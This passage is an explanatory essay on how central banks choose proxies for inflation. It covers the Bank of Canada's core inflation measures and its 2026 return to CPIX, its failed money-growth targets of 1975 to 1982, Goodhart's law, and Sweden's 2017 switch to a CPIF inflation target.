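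Another reason mortgage interest is on the list is that it goes up when the Bank raises its rate to bring inflation down, which pushes up headline inflation. Many Canadians have mortgages with fixed terms and move to the new rate only when they renew, so the effect can last for years. If the Bank steered by an index that included mortgage interest, it could mistake the effect of its last rate rise for a reason to raise the rate again.

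Any fixed list can mislead because it reflects which prices were volatile in the past. If a shortage suddenly makes cars expensive, CPIX will include the full increase, because cars are not on the list. CPIX would also still exclude a listed price that began to rise steadily.

### Deciding every month what to leave out

In 2016 the Bank replaced CPIX with three measures that have no fixed list of excluded items. It had compared the candidates beforehand and, according to Kronick and colleagues, found that the new measures followed headline inflation more closely than CPIX did, were less volatile than headline inflation, were related to its underlying drivers, and were easy to understand and explain. Kronick and colleagues doubt the last point.

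CPI-trim ranks a month's price changes from lowest to highest, drops the bottom and top 20%, weighted by consumer spending, and averages the remaining 60%. CPI-median takes the price change in the middle of the same ranking, with half of spending on either side. CPI-common uses a statistical model to estimate how much of each price change is shared with other prices.

An invented basket of ten items, each with a tenth of spending, shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose that over a year gasoline falls by 15% and phone plans by 4%. Clothing and furniture rise by 1%, cars and bread by 2%, restaurant meals by 4%, rent by 5%, mortgage interest by 8% and fresh vegetables by 11%. (The real measures use monthly changes and actual spending shares.)

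| Measure | What it leaves out here | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | nothing | 1.5% |
| CPIXFET | gasoline, bread, restaurant meals, vegetables | 2.2% |
| CPIX | gasoline, mortgage interest, vegetables | 1.6% |
| CPI-trim | gasoline, phone plans, mortgage interest, vegetables | 2.5% |
| CPI-median | everything except the middle of the list | 2.0% |

The best guide among these figures depends on whether phone plans keep getting cheaper. CPI-trim is higher than CPIX mainly because it excludes phone plans. If their prices are falling because of a brief price war, it makes sense to exclude them. But if they fall every year because the technology keeps improving, CPI-trim will keep excluding a lasting source of low inflation and will tend to read too high. None of the formulas can be used to tell a price war from a trend, because they use only the size of the price change or the identity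 of the item.

The Bank also calculates other measures, such as CPIW, which keeps every component in the index but gives less weight to those whose prices vary more. A central bank with this many measures will nearly always find two that give conflicting readings, and it then has to explain which one it is relying on.

### Why the Bank gave up CPI-common

The Bank stopped using CPI-common as a preferred measure in 2022. The trouble lay in how the model works. In its simplest form, a model of this kind splits inflation in component $i$ in month $t$ into two parts:

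$$\pi_{i,t} = \lambda_i F_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

$F_t$ is a movement common to all prices, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly component $i$ follows it, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the movement specific to that component. Nobody observes $F_t$ or $\lambda_i$, so statisticians estimate both from the whole history of prices. Each new month of data changes the estimates, including those for months long past.

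While inflation was low and stable, these revisions caused little difficulty. When prices surged across the economy after the pandemic, the model's estimates for earlier months changed by unusually large amounts. Mendes gave this as the reason for dropping the measure, which had become difficult to use in real time. Kronick and colleagues also say it lost favour because of the revisions, citing an October 2022 speech by Tiff Macklem, the Bank's governor.

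A central bank has to act on the first version of a figure. If the figure for March is published as 2% in April and revised to 3% a year later, the revised figure may be the better estimate of underlying inflation, but it came too late to affect the interest rate in April. Revisions can also make a measure's past performance look better than it was, because the revised figures may show an early warning that nobody had at the time.

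The Bank has not ruled out such models. In 2025 it was testing multivariate core trend inflation, or MCT, which estimates how much of inflation will last and how much of that lasting part is common to many prices. This distinction is useful because a change in the interest rate affects spending across the economy but can do little about, say, a shortage of rental housing. Recent MCT figures also get revised, because the model uses data from later months to estimate earlier ones. Large shocks had led to big revisions in CPI-common's past figures, but according to Mendes, the Bank's tests suggested that this would not happen with MCT.

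### Mortgage interest and CPI-trim

CPI-trim had a less obvious fault. It leaves out the top 20% of price increases, and after the Bank began raising its interest rate in 2022, mortgage interest rose fast enough to be left out, as it should have been. But mortgage interest is a fairly large part of the index, so for a long time it took up much of that 20%, and other increases that would otherwise have been left out, including temporary ones, stayed in the average.

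The invented basket shows the same effect. Vegetables and mortgage interest fill the top 20%, so rent stays in. Removing mortgage interest before sorting pushes most of the rent increase into the top group, leaves in more of the drop in phone prices, and lowers the trimmed figure from 2.5% to 1.9%.

The actual difference was almost as large. In December 2024, CPI-trim was 2.5%, while a version that removed mortgage interest before trimming was 2.1%. Mendes said the lower figure was much closer to the Bank's view of underlying inflation at the time. The fault therefore raised the measure just as the Bank was trying to judge whether its earlier rate rises had done enough.

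He described a remedy that would correct the proxies without changing the target, which was to exclude mortgage interest from all the core measures. A central bank could also remove mortgage interest from the inflation index it targets. When the Bank asked about housing costs in its consultations, most private-sector economists and consumer groups wanted to keep mortgage interest in the index because it is a major household cost. Some participants thought that removing it, or adopting a target like Sweden's that excludes it, was worth considering.

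### If core and headline inflation part for years

The Bank of Canada can safely use core inflation as a guide to headline inflation only if the two are about equal over time. The Bank's *Inflation* page defines the target by headline inflation alone, so a long gap between the two would not change the target.

Suppose energy and food prices rise faster than other prices for a decade, so that headline inflation is always half a percentage point above core inflation. A bank that keeps core inflation at 2% will have headline inflation of 2.5%. After ten years, prices will be about 5% higher than if it had hit its 2% target for headline inflation. To get headline inflation back to 2%, the bank would have to aim for core inflation of 1.5%. If headline inflation were instead half a point below core inflation, the bank would have to accept core inflation of 2.5%.

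In symbols, if core inflation exceeds headline inflation by a lasting amount $d$, the set point for core inflation consistent with the target is

$$2\% + d.$$

The hard part is knowing whether $d$ will last. If a central bank lowers its set point for core inflation because of a temporary rise in oil prices, it is reacting to the kind of price change it used core inflation to ignore.

So far Canada has not had a gap between core and headline inflation that lasted for decades. According to Kronick and colleagues, CPIX, CPI-trim, CPI-median and CPI-common each differed from headline inflation by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average from January 1993 to December 2025. But an average over 33 years can hide several years in which core inflation was above headline inflation and several in which it was below, and a committee setting interest rates has to deal with those years one at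 a time.

In 2025 the Bank of Canada faced a gap that looked temporary but was large enough to affect its decisions. It told the public that its preferred core measures were overstating underlying inflation and gave a lower figure of its own. It did not announce a new set point for core inflation.

### The disagreement of autumn 2025

In August 2025 the preferred core measures, by then only CPI-trim and CPI-median, were about 1.1 percentage points above headline inflation, which was 1.9%. Without the effect of indirect taxes, headline inflation would have been 2.4%, so the end of the carbon tax accounted for nearly half of the gap. The Bank still had to explain the remaining 0.6 points or so.

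Most of the other evidence fell in between. Alternative core measures were around 2.5%. The Bank also found that, among the 55 components of the index, the share rising by more than 3% was above its historical average and the share rising by less than 1% was slightly below. Mendes said this pattern had previously accompanied headline inflation of about 2.5%. MCT was lower, at slightly above 2%, because the pressure common to many prices had returned to normal while inflation persisted in some sectors.

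The September figures were similar. CPI-trim rose to 3.1%, CPI-median stayed at 3.2%, CPIX rose to 2.8% and CPIXFET stayed at 2.4%. The shares of fast-rising and slow-rising components suggested inflation of 2% to 2.5%. The Bank of Canada put underlying inflation near 2.5% and noted that the three-month rates of the core measures had come down.

This assessment was lower than three of the four core measures and below their average of nearly 2.9%. The Bank reached it by giving considerable weight to the breadth of price increases. It also had reason to expect inflation to ease, because softening rental markets should slow the rise in housing costs and businesses' input costs were no longer growing unusually fast. These were sensible considerations, and the carbon tax and mortgage interest had shown that a single formula can mislead. But outsiders could not replicate the Bank's judgement as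 they could CPI-trim. If anyone had suspected the Bank of wanting a reason to cut rates, neither they nor the Bank could easily have proved their case.

Mendes said that at the time of the July and September 2025 decisions, underlying inflation was roughly half a percentage point below the preferred measures, and that a difference of that size can determine whether the Bank holds or cuts its rate.

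Later figures gave the assessment some support. Signal49's *Canada's Inflation Rate Remained Steady in November* reports that both CPI-trim and CPI-median fell from 3.0% in October to 2.8% in November 2025, while headline inflation was 2.2%. These preferred measures had moved about halfway towards 2.5% since September. This does not prove that 2.5% was right for September, because underlying inflation may have fallen since then, as the Bank expected.

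CPI-trim in September 2025 matched headline inflation a year later by coincidence. Both were 3.1%, so a simple comparison would have favoured CPI-trim, but a war in the Middle East that it could not have predicted had since pushed up energy prices. Inflation excluding energy was only 2.1% in September 2026, so without the war the same CPI-trim reading might have looked a full percentage point too high.

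### How the emphasis kept moving

The Bank of Canada's explanations confused many of the people who followed it most closely. In 2025 it explained at length why its preferred measures were not accurate. FXStreet's *Canada* (2026) reported that in January 2026 analysts at the National Bank of Canada, a commercial bank, saw a renewed emphasis on CPI-trim and CPI-median in the central bank's quarterly report and said they would watch both more closely. It also quoted them as saying that the central bank should choose a measure with fixed exclusions "for both simplicity and flexibility", which it did ten months later.

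The same analysts had published a study in November 2025 showing that the Bank of Canada had featured different combinations of core measures in its quarterly reports since 2021. Investors trying to predict the next interest rate decision want to know which measure matters most. If the Bank features a different one every few months, they cannot easily tell whether the economy has changed or only the Bank's description of it.

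The Bank of Canada's *Stakeholder views on the 2026 monetary policy framework renewal* records similar complaints. From September 2025 to February 2026, the Bank met 59 people from 37 organisations, including banks, pension funds, unions and consumer groups. Many private-sector economists said the Bank had used too many measures over the past decade. Most participants wanted it to put less weight on its preferred core measures and to speak mainly about headline inflation. Private-sector economists liked CPIX because it helped predict inflation and they could easily calculate it themselves.

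Participants wanted different things from a core measure, however. Some asked for a single measure that the Bank would actually use to set its interest rate, though most accepted that no single measure is perfect. Participants generally welcomed the Bank's plan to publish a dashboard of inflation indicators but asked that it include only a handful. Consumer groups complained that the Bank seemed to write for financial markets and business leaders. An easily calculated measure like CPIX is much more useful to a pension fund economist than to a household whose grocery bill is rising.

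### The renewal of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the Bank and the government announced their new agreement, which keeps the target at 2% until the end of 2031. Macklem announced the choice of core measures separately, in a speech in Toronto on 24 November. Head Topics' *Bank of Canada Renewed Inflation Mandate Targets Two Percent Goal* reports that CPIX became the Bank's main core measure again and that CPI-trim stayed as the second. The Bank dropped CPI-median as a preferred measure after ten years.

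CPIX excludes the same eight components every month, so people can calculate it themselves and know in advance what it will leave out. CPI-trim has the advantage of being able to exclude an unusual price change in any part of the index. If the two measures disagree, the Bank can look for a price that one includes and the other excludes. Keeping both also makes it harder to ignore an increase outside the eight components.

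The Bank also changed the role of core inflation in its public explanations. Libnanews' *Canada* reports that the Bank launched its dashboard and intends to focus on its forecast for headline inflation and explain any difference between that forecast and the indicators it follows. HeadTopics reports that Macklem called headline inflation the Bank's "North Star" and rejected the idea that markets could predict interest rates from one or two indicators.

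The same summary confuses the Bank's guide with its objective. It quotes Macklem as calling CPIX "a clear and well-understood objective" in place since 1995, but BNN Bloomberg reported that he was describing the 2% target. CPIX became the Bank's guide only in 2001 and has never been the objective.

The new agreement also leaves out a statement about employment. In the earlier agreement, as MNI published it, the Bank and the government said that monetary policy should continue to support maximum sustainable employment, but that nobody can measure this level directly and it depends largely on things other than monetary policy. HeadTopics reports that the new agreement also omits passages about the effects of climate change on the economy and the financial system.

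The Bank of Canada's *Consulting with Canadians on the monetary policy framework* reports that some stakeholders wanted the agreement to restate the focus on inflation and put less emphasis on employment. Labour organisations wanted an explicit employment goal alongside the inflation target, while one think tank wanted to keep the existing language on employment. Some participants suggested a higher inflation target, such as 3%.

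The change may have little practical effect, since the Bank still intends to pursue maximum sustainable employment when conditions warrant. But anyone who wants to hold the Bank accountable for employment can now cite less of the agreement.

### The argument over using core inflation at all

In *Measuring Inflation: The Core Is Rotten* (2011), James Bullard, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argued against the emphasis on core inflation. He wanted the U.S. Federal Reserve to focus on headline inflation, because households have to pay for food and energy. Leaving out those prices could also mislead the central bank if they kept rising faster than others.

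Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, defended core inflation in a 2007 speech, *Headline versus Core Inflation in the Conduct of Monetary Policy*. He agreed that a central bank should ultimately control headline inflation. But he thought core inflation was the better guide to the next decision, because a bank that responds to every rise in energy prices may cause needless swings in the economy.

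The two men disagreed less about the objective than about how excluded prices usually behave. If gasoline makes up 4% of spending, a 30% rise in its price adds 1.2 percentage points to headline inflation. If the price then stays at its new level, that contribution falls to zero after a year, and an interest rate increase would mostly take effect too late to offset it. If gasoline instead rises by another 30% every year, headline inflation will stay high, and a central bank that looks only at core inflation will keep missing its target. Core inflation is the same in both cases as long as other prices do not respond.

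The Canadian record partly supports both sides. Core and headline inflation have been about equal on average since 1993, so excluding some prices has not caused the lasting error that worried Bullard, which favours Mishkin. But if core inflation is a better guide to the future, it should also forecast headline inflation better, and Kronick and colleagues found that the core measures did not consistently do so compared with headline inflation itself. No core measure reliably outperformed the others either. These comparisons are hard to interpret because, as Svensson argued, if the Bank responds well to a warning, the inflation that the warning predicted never appears.

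Kronick and colleagues argue that the Bank should keep improving its core measures for its own analysis but explain its decisions with a forecast of headline inflation. At each interest rate announcement, it would publish that forecast for about the next two years, along with the interest rate path it expects to bring inflation to 2%. The Bank currently publishes forecasts with every second announcement and does not publish its intended interest rate path.

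Part of their case is that households can use a forecast of headline inflation more easily than a core measure. A measure that leaves out gasoline and some food seems out of touch to people whose budgets depend on those prices, while headline inflation is the figure they see in the news. Under the proposal, people would also be less likely to confuse the target with the guide, because the Bank would no longer need to defend a particular core measure whenever it changed its interest rate.

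One objection is that people may take a published interest rate path as a promise. If the economy changes and the Bank departs from the path, they may think it made a mistake or no longer cares about the target. Kronick and colleagues reply that the Bank can explain the conditions behind the path and say why it has revised it. They point to the central banks of New Zealand and Norway, which already publish such paths. Norway's central bank found that doing so reduced market volatility and brought expectations closer to its own.

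As in Svensson's model, the Bank of Canada's inflation forecast for two years ahead should nearly always be 2%. The forecast therefore does not show whether the Bank has judged the economy correctly, and much of the useful information is in the interest rate path the Bank thinks it needs to reach 2%. If the Bank has underestimated how long inflation will last, it may publish a path that is too low and still forecast 2%. Core measures that outsiders can calculate give them some protection against this. For instance, they can ask why the Bank expects inflation to fall when CPIX is rising, and compare its answer with what happens later.

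The Bank's new approach comes close to this advice by putting the headline forecast first. It also keeps two prominent core measures and a public dashboard, which seems wise as long as the Bank explains disagreements among the measures the same way whether they support higher or lower rates.

### A failure of forecasting or of communication?

The Bank has admitted to both. Macklem said that policymakers had been "too slow to recognize the persistence of inflationary pressures" after the pandemic and had failed to see how broadly those pressures were spreading. Carolyn Rogers, the Bank's senior deputy governor, had said in March 2026 that the Bank's models underestimated how much the supply shock would affect prices, after decades of low and stable inflation (CityNews, *Bank of Canada rethinking inflation framework amid persistent shocks*, 2026).

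Macklem also admitted that the Bank had explained itself poorly. Canadians found it confusing to hear about measures that leave out food and gasoline, and some people in financial markets felt that the Bank was "moving the inflation goalposts". These complaints were about which measures the Bank chose and how it talked about them, so they would have been just as reasonable if its forecasts had been excellent.

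The return to CPIX fits the second problem better. It gives markets a measure that the Bank does not re-estimate with each month of data, and it meets the request for a measure that economists can replicate. But there is little evidence that CPIX forecasts better than the measures it replaced. The Bank judged those measures superior in 2016, and Kronick and colleagues found no clear winner when they compared them with CPIX ten years later.

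There was also a real measurement problem, and CPIX solves part of it. CPIX always excludes mortgage interest, so it cannot have the fault that raised CPI-trim in 2024. In September 2025 it was 2.8%, closer than CPI-trim to the Bank's assessed rate of about 2.5%, though CPIXFET was closer still at 2.4%. The assessed rate is the Bank's own judgement, so agreement with it is weak evidence of accuracy.

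The Bank is relying mainly on other changes to recognise a lasting shock sooner. Libnanews reports that the Bank plans to combine official statistics with faster data, surveys, observations from particular sectors and a range of scenarios, and that it may act sooner if price increases spread or threaten to change what households and businesses expect. The Bank raised interest rates in October 2026, when inflation excluding energy was 2.1%, which suggests that it had already started to give these risks more weight before it changed its core measures.

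CPIX also leaves out gasoline, fruit and vegetables, so it will not settle households' complaint either. The Bank can answer them better by talking first about headline inflation. That will be harder when energy prices push headline inflation well above 2% and the Bank thinks it should wait, because it will again have to explain why a price increase everyone can see is not yet a reason to raise interest rates.

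## Money growth targets and Sweden's change of price index

In 2025 Canada's preferred core measures differed from headline inflation by about a percentage point. Half a century earlier, the Bank of Canada had steered by a much worse proxy, the growth of the money stock. It hit its money growth targets almost every year while inflation climbed back to around 10%. Sweden's official inflation target later used a price index that included mortgage interest, so when its central bank, the Riksbank, raised its interest rate to bring inflation down, the immediate effect was to raise the official figure.

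### Why central banks targeted money growth

The argument for money targets starts from the quantity equation,

$$MV = PY.$$

$M$ is the stock of money, $P$ the price level and $Y$ real output, so $PY$ is total spending on final goods and services. Velocity, $V$, is the number of times a year that the average dollar pays for final output. Statisticians calculate it as $PY/M$, so the equation $MV = PY$ always holds. Using it to make a prediction requires an assumption about how velocity will behave.

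For modest changes, the equation can be written in growth rates:

$$\text{money growth} + \text{velocity growth} = \text{inflation} + \text{output growth}.$$

Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 4.5% and expects output to grow by 2.5% and velocity to stay the same. It should aim for money growth of 7%. If velocity then rises by 5% and output grows as expected, inflation will be 9.5%. The bank will have missed its inflation objective by five percentage points even though it hit its money target. To get 4.5% inflation, it would have had to hold money growth to 2%, which it could have known only by predicting the change in velocity.

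*Canada's Money Targeting Experiment* (Cleveland Fed, 1998), by the economist Paul Gomme, gives two main reasons why velocity changes. When interest rates rise, people keep less of their wealth in cash and in accounts that pay no interest, so each remaining dollar is used more often. New financial products can have the same effect. Cash machines, for example, let people hold less cash on average, because they no longer had to withdraw large sums to save trips to the bank.

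Supporters of money targets knew this but thought that the demand for money was stable enough over several years. Milton Friedman had called for low, steady money growth in 1960. According to *Monetary Targeting* (Argy, Brennan and Stevens 1989), he thought that changes in the money stock could greatly affect the economy in the short run but would eventually affect only prices. Since economists understood the short-run effects poorly, he wanted central banks to follow a rule instead of trying to smooth every fluctuation. The idea became persuasive in the early 1970s because money and prices had both grown fast in one country after another.

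### Canada's M1 target, 1975–1982

In November 1975 Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, announced a target for the growth of M1, a narrow measure of money consisting of currency and chartered-bank demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. Inflation was about 10%. The first target band was 10% to 15% a year, and the Bank planned to lower it step by step, an approach known as gradualism. The Bank feared that an abrupt cut in money growth would cause heavy unemployment, because people had come to expect high inflation.

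The Bank still used the interest rate as its instrument. Bouey (1982) explained in *Monetary Policy*, a lecture near the end of the experiment, that M1 had helped the Bank judge where to set the rate. The Bank chose M1 because it had moved fairly steadily with total spending and with short-term interest rates.

The policy was very successful at hitting its target. M1 grew by 10.9% in 1976 and by 6.2% in 1980, when the target band was 5% to 9%. In the six years to 1981, growth fell outside the band only once, when it was a tenth of a percentage point too low. Inflation fell at first, but the government had also imposed wage and price controls in October 1975, and the two effects are hard to separate. Inflation rose again from 1977 and was around 10% from 1979 to 1982. The Bank formally dropped the target in November 1982.

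The trouble was that Canadians needed less and less M1 to do the same amount of business. Banks had been giving companies cheaper loans if the companies left part of the money in a demand deposit that paid no interest, but began to end this practice in the mid-1970s. They also began moving companies' balances into interest-bearing accounts overnight. The official figures used end-of-day balances, so this money dropped out of M1 even though companies could spend it the next morning.

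Households followed after banks changed how they paid interest on savings. Savings accounts had paid interest on the lowest balance of the month, so a customer with $1,000 for thirty days and $10 on the thirty-first earned interest on $10. From 1979 banks offered accounts that paid interest on each day's balance, which made it worthwhile to keep money in savings until it was needed. In 1981 they added accounts that paid daily interest and allowed cheques, and M1 included neither kind.

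Gomme cites an estimate that these shifts had reduced the demand for M1 by 28% by 1982. In *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy in the Twenty-First Century*, Charles Freedman, who was a deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, put the decline in the early 1980s alone at about 15%. M1 was growing slowly, as the Bank intended, but monetary policy was much looser than the Bank thought.

The Bank had noticed the earlier shifts and adjusted its targets for them. It could not do so in 1981, when the new chequing accounts drew so much money out of M1 that its growth fell below the target band. To follow the target strictly, the Bank would have had to lower interest rates while inflation was around 10%. Bouey said the Bank had at times known that M1 was misleading but could not reliably estimate by how much until long afterwards.

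Freedman thought a second fault mattered almost as much. Demand for M1 responded strongly to interest rates, which made M1 easy to control but meant that a small rate rise was enough to bring it back to target. He added that the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) might even fall.

Suppose inflation rises by three points, so that people want to hold 3% more money, and each one-point rise in the interest rate reduces the amount they want to hold by 2%. The bank can return M1 to its path by raising the rate 1.5 points. But the real interest rate still falls by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes cheaper just when the bank wanted to discourage it. This would happen even if nobody had invented a new kind of account.

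### Britain and West Germany

Britain announced a target in 1976 for M3, a broad measure that includes nearly all bank deposits, and soon narrowed it to deposits in sterling. West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had set its first target in late 1974, for what it called central bank money, which was currency plus the reserves banks had to hold against their deposits. The change in velocity in each country can be calculated from the averages that Argy and colleagues compiled, by adding inflation to output growth and subtracting money growth.

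| Country and period | Money growth | Inflation | Output growth | Implied velocity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1971 to early 1975 | 14.0% | 8.7% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Canada, 1975 to 1982 (target) | 6.6% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Britain, 1971 to early 1976 | 16.9% | 14.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Britain, 1976 to 1986 (target) | 14.0% | 9.3% | 2.1% | −2.6% |
| West Germany, 1971 to 1974 | 9.9% | 7.2% | 2.1% | −0.6% |
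| West Germany, from 1975 (target) | 6.9% | 3.4% | 2.3% | −1.2% |

Canada more than halved its money growth, but average inflation did not fall. After it gave up the target, M1 grew by 6.0% a year, only slightly less than before, and inflation averaged 3.1%, the same as in the 1960s, when M1 growth was 5.9%. Similar M1 growth could therefore accompany inflation of 3% or nearly 9%, depending on how velocity changed.

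In Britain the error was in the opposite direction. Sterling M3 grew by 20.0% in the 1980 target period, against a band of 7% to 11%, even though the economy was weakening sharply and inflation was falling. The government had just abolished the "corset", a restriction on the growth of banks' deposits, and business that had gone elsewhere returned to the banks. Sterling M3 overshot its targets again from 1984 to 1986 while inflation stayed near 5%. A government that set policy by these figures would have tightened far more than necessary. Britain dropped the sterling M3 target in 1986 and kept one for M0, which is roughly currency plus the banks' working balances at the central bank.

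West German velocity changed much less, and inflation fell along with money growth. This may be partly because the Bundesbank targeted central bank money, which changed less than a narrow measure like M1 would have when customers moved money from one kind of deposit to another. The Bundesbank also allowed for velocity when it set each target, by adding up the inflation it considered unavoidable, the expected growth of output and the expected change in velocity.

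The Bundesbank was also willing to miss its targets. In 1977 and 1978 it let money grow well above target to slow the rise of the Deutschmark against the dollar, and it did much the same in 1986 and 1987. Across the nine countries that Argy and colleagues studied, central banks met fewer than half of their 140 annual targets and overshot four times as often as they undershot. Inflation fell while the targets were in force in every country except Italy, which was repeatedly unable to keep to its targets, and Canada, which had one of the best records of hitting them.

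### Goodhart's remark and the Lucas critique

Charles Goodhart worked on monetary policy as an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s he and Andrew Crockett tried to show that the demand for money was predictable, but the attempt failed with the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*. The British authorities had adopted a new approach to monetary policy in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984, a reprint of his 1975 paper) calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". The authorities had expected to influence money growth through interest rates, but M3 grew by 25% in both 1972 and 1973.

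At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it to control the economy. He had noticed that the relation between money and spending had broken down in many countries, most dramatically for whichever measure of money the authorities had chosen to target. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, and says he never expected people to use it seriously.

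That account overstates the evidence available in 1975. Canada announced its first target only in November 1975 and Britain in July 1976, though the British authorities had already used money as an internal guide for several years. The best-known failures of money targets came after Goodhart's remark, which makes it more impressive as a prediction but also means that he had little evidence for it at the time.

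The American economist Robert Lucas reached a similar conclusion through theoretical argument. Economists used to forecast the effects of a new policy using relationships estimated from past data. Lucas objected that these relationships depend on how people make decisions, which changes when policy changes, so estimates made under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

The standard example is unemployment and inflation. Suppose unemployment is

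$$u = u^* - b\,(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages, and $u^*$ the unemployment rate when they guessed correctly. Take $u^* = 6\%$ and $b = 0.5$. If inflation has moved unpredictably around 2% for years and people always expect 2%, the data will show that every extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government might conclude that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 4%. But once people see inflation running at 6%, they will expect 6%, and unemployment will go back to 6%. The statistician estimated $b$ correctly. The forecast fails because it treats $\pi^e$ as a constant.

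Goodhart says his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, since people usually have an incentive to change their behaviour once the authorities start steering by a measure. He also considers the law broader than the critique, because it covers the authorities too. Once they announce a target, they want to be seen to meet it, and they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation to claim success.

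### Did the targeting break the relationship?

One explanation for Canada's failure is bad luck. Companies took their cash management methods from the United States. Credit unions and trust companies introduced the daily interest accounts before the chartered banks did, and the banks had to match them or lose customers. On this view, the new products would have arrived whether or not the Bank of Canada had a target for M1. Many economists at the time attributed such innovations to deregulation, but Freedman pointed out that Canada had removed its interest rate controls more than a decade earlier.

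The alternative explanation is that the target itself changed what banks did. If M1 grew too fast, the Bank of Canada raised interest rates, which reduced the banks' lending. The banks therefore had a common interest in keeping M1 down, which they could do by moving customers into accounts that M1 excluded. Gomme notes that the banks had this incentive collectively, not individually, but six large banks dominated the system and he does not find it hard to imagine that they acted together.

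Banks may have discouraged demand deposits to hold down the national M1 figure, but the evidence is thin. A bank that did so would have given up cheap funds while its competitors shared the benefit. The credit unions and trust companies that led the way already had deposits outside M1, so they had no reason to help the banks keep it down. Ordinary competition for customers explains their behaviour better.

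Bouey offered a third explanation, which seems the most convincing. He attributed the pace of innovation to inflation and high interest rates, helped by computers. A company with $1 million in a demand deposit gives up $30,000 a year when interest rates are 3% and $150,000 when they are 15%, enough to pay for a good deal of cash management. The Bank's own rate rises helped make M1 so expensive to hold, so its attempt to control inflation did weaken the relationship. But the same rate rises would have had much the same effect if the Bank had never announced a target for M1.

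The explanations lead to different advice. If M1 was a poor choice, the Bank of Canada should have picked another measure. M2, which includes savings deposits, kept growing strongly in the late 1970s while inflation was high and slowed sharply before inflation fell. Some economists had recommended it throughout. But if any measure fails once a central bank relies on it, M2 would have failed too. West Germany's experience is evidence against that claim, since the Bundesbank targeted money for more than a decade without a comparable breakdown. Britain's experience suggests that a broad measure is not necessarily safe. The Bank of Canada searched for a replacement after 1982 and found none stable enough.

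The Bank kept using money figures in a smaller role. Staff compared them with the Bank's forecasts, and if money was growing fast when the forecast showed low inflation, they checked whether a new financial product could explain the growth. If they found none, they reconsidered the forecast. In 1991 the Bank and the government adopted a target for inflation itself.

Freedman quotes Bouey as saying "We did not abandon M1, M1 abandoned us", but Bouey still thought the targets had been of some use. He said in his 1982 lecture that without them central banks would have raised interest rates later, if at all, because restraint is never popular and a published target helped them justify it. A proxy can therefore help a central bank do something it already knows it should do, even when the proxy is a poor measure of how much to do. But this works only if people believe in the target, and they had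 less reason to once M1 growth and inflation were moving in opposite directions.

### Mortgage interest in Sweden's inflation target

When Sweden announced its inflation target in 1993, the Riksbank defined it by the consumer price index (CPI), which included homeowners' mortgage interest. The Riksbank's *The CPIF as target variable for monetary policy* explains that changes in the bank's interest rate therefore had large, direct effects on the CPI that were unrelated to underlying inflation. These effects went in the wrong direction, because raising the rate to lower inflation increased mortgage interest and pushed the CPI up.

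Suppose mortgage interest makes up 4% of the index and the Riksbank raises its rate by one point, which takes mortgage rates from 4% to 5%. Homeowners' interest costs go up by a quarter, and the CPI goes up by 1%. If inflation was 2.5%, it rises to 3.5% before the higher rate has had time to slow the rise in other prices. A series of rate rises can distort the CPI for years.

Conversely, when a central bank cuts its rate because inflation is too low, CPI inflation first falls further. If the bank reacted to each new CPI figure without allowing for this effect, it would keep cutting in response to falls that its own cuts had caused.

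The CPIF is the consumer price index with a fixed interest rate. It leaves out the effect of changes in mortgage rates, so the one-point rate rise in the example adds nothing to it. CPIF inflation then falls as the higher rate slows other prices, which makes the CPIF a better guide to whether policy is working. According to the Riksbank's *CPIF target variable for monetary policy*, the CPIF had been the bank's operational target for several years by 2017, although the official target still referred to the CPI.

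Canada's index also counts mortgage interest, but the Bank of Canada kept it as the official target. The Riksbank instead made the proxy its official target.

### Correcting the target or moving it?

On 6 September 2017 the Riksbank's Executive Board decided to target a 2% yearly rise in the CPIF. It also introduced a "variation band" of 1% to 3% to show that inflation normally moves around the target and that monetary policy cannot control it in detail. The Riksbank said the changes would not affect its monetary policy. According to the Riksbank's *Monetary policy minutes* (2017), the board left its interest rate at −0.50% at the same meeting and still expected the first increase in mid-2018.

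The change of index was arguably a correction, because the Sveriges Riksbank Act makes price stability the objective of monetary policy and leaves the Riksbank to specify it. The Riksbank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2016) specified it as a 2% rise in the CPI, and the Riksbank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2017) as a 2% rise in the CPIF. If price stability is the true objective, the CPI was only a way of measuring it, and had a known fault. The switch also aligned the official target with the figure the Riksbank was already using, so outsiders could judge the bank by what it was trying to do.

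However, people had been able to hold the Riksbank to a published target, and that target now applied to a different index. If the CPI rose by 3% and the CPIF by 2%, the Riksbank would have missed its target before September 2017 but hit it afterwards. Mortgage interest is a real expense, and a household whose payments have gone up by a quarter will not feel that prices are stable just because the CPIF leaves out the increase. The Riksbank also made the decision itself, whereas in Canada the government has to agree to a change of target.

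The timing gives some support to a suspicious reading. Interest rates were expected to rise next, which would push CPI inflation above CPIF inflation and put a bank with a CPI target under pressure to raise rates faster. Before the announcement, Torbjörn Isaksson, an economist at Nordea, called the new framework a small step towards flexibility that "may make the Riksbank less eager to act" when inflation missed the target (Adam 2017, *Sweden's Riksbank Sits Tight as Currency Strengthens*).

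There is still a stronger case for calling the switch from the CPI to the CPIF a correction than a change of objective. The CPI includes mortgage interest, so raising the policy rate pushed it up and cutting the rate pushed it down. Removing that effect did not favour high or low inflation. The target stayed at 2%, and the Riksbank had used the CPIF long before it knew which way rates would go in 2018. But the switch did change what the Riksbank had promised. Someone who cares about the cost of living, including mortgages, could reasonably say that it dropped part of the objective, though one could also say that the purpose set in law never changed.

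### Svensson's estimate of the cost of low inflation

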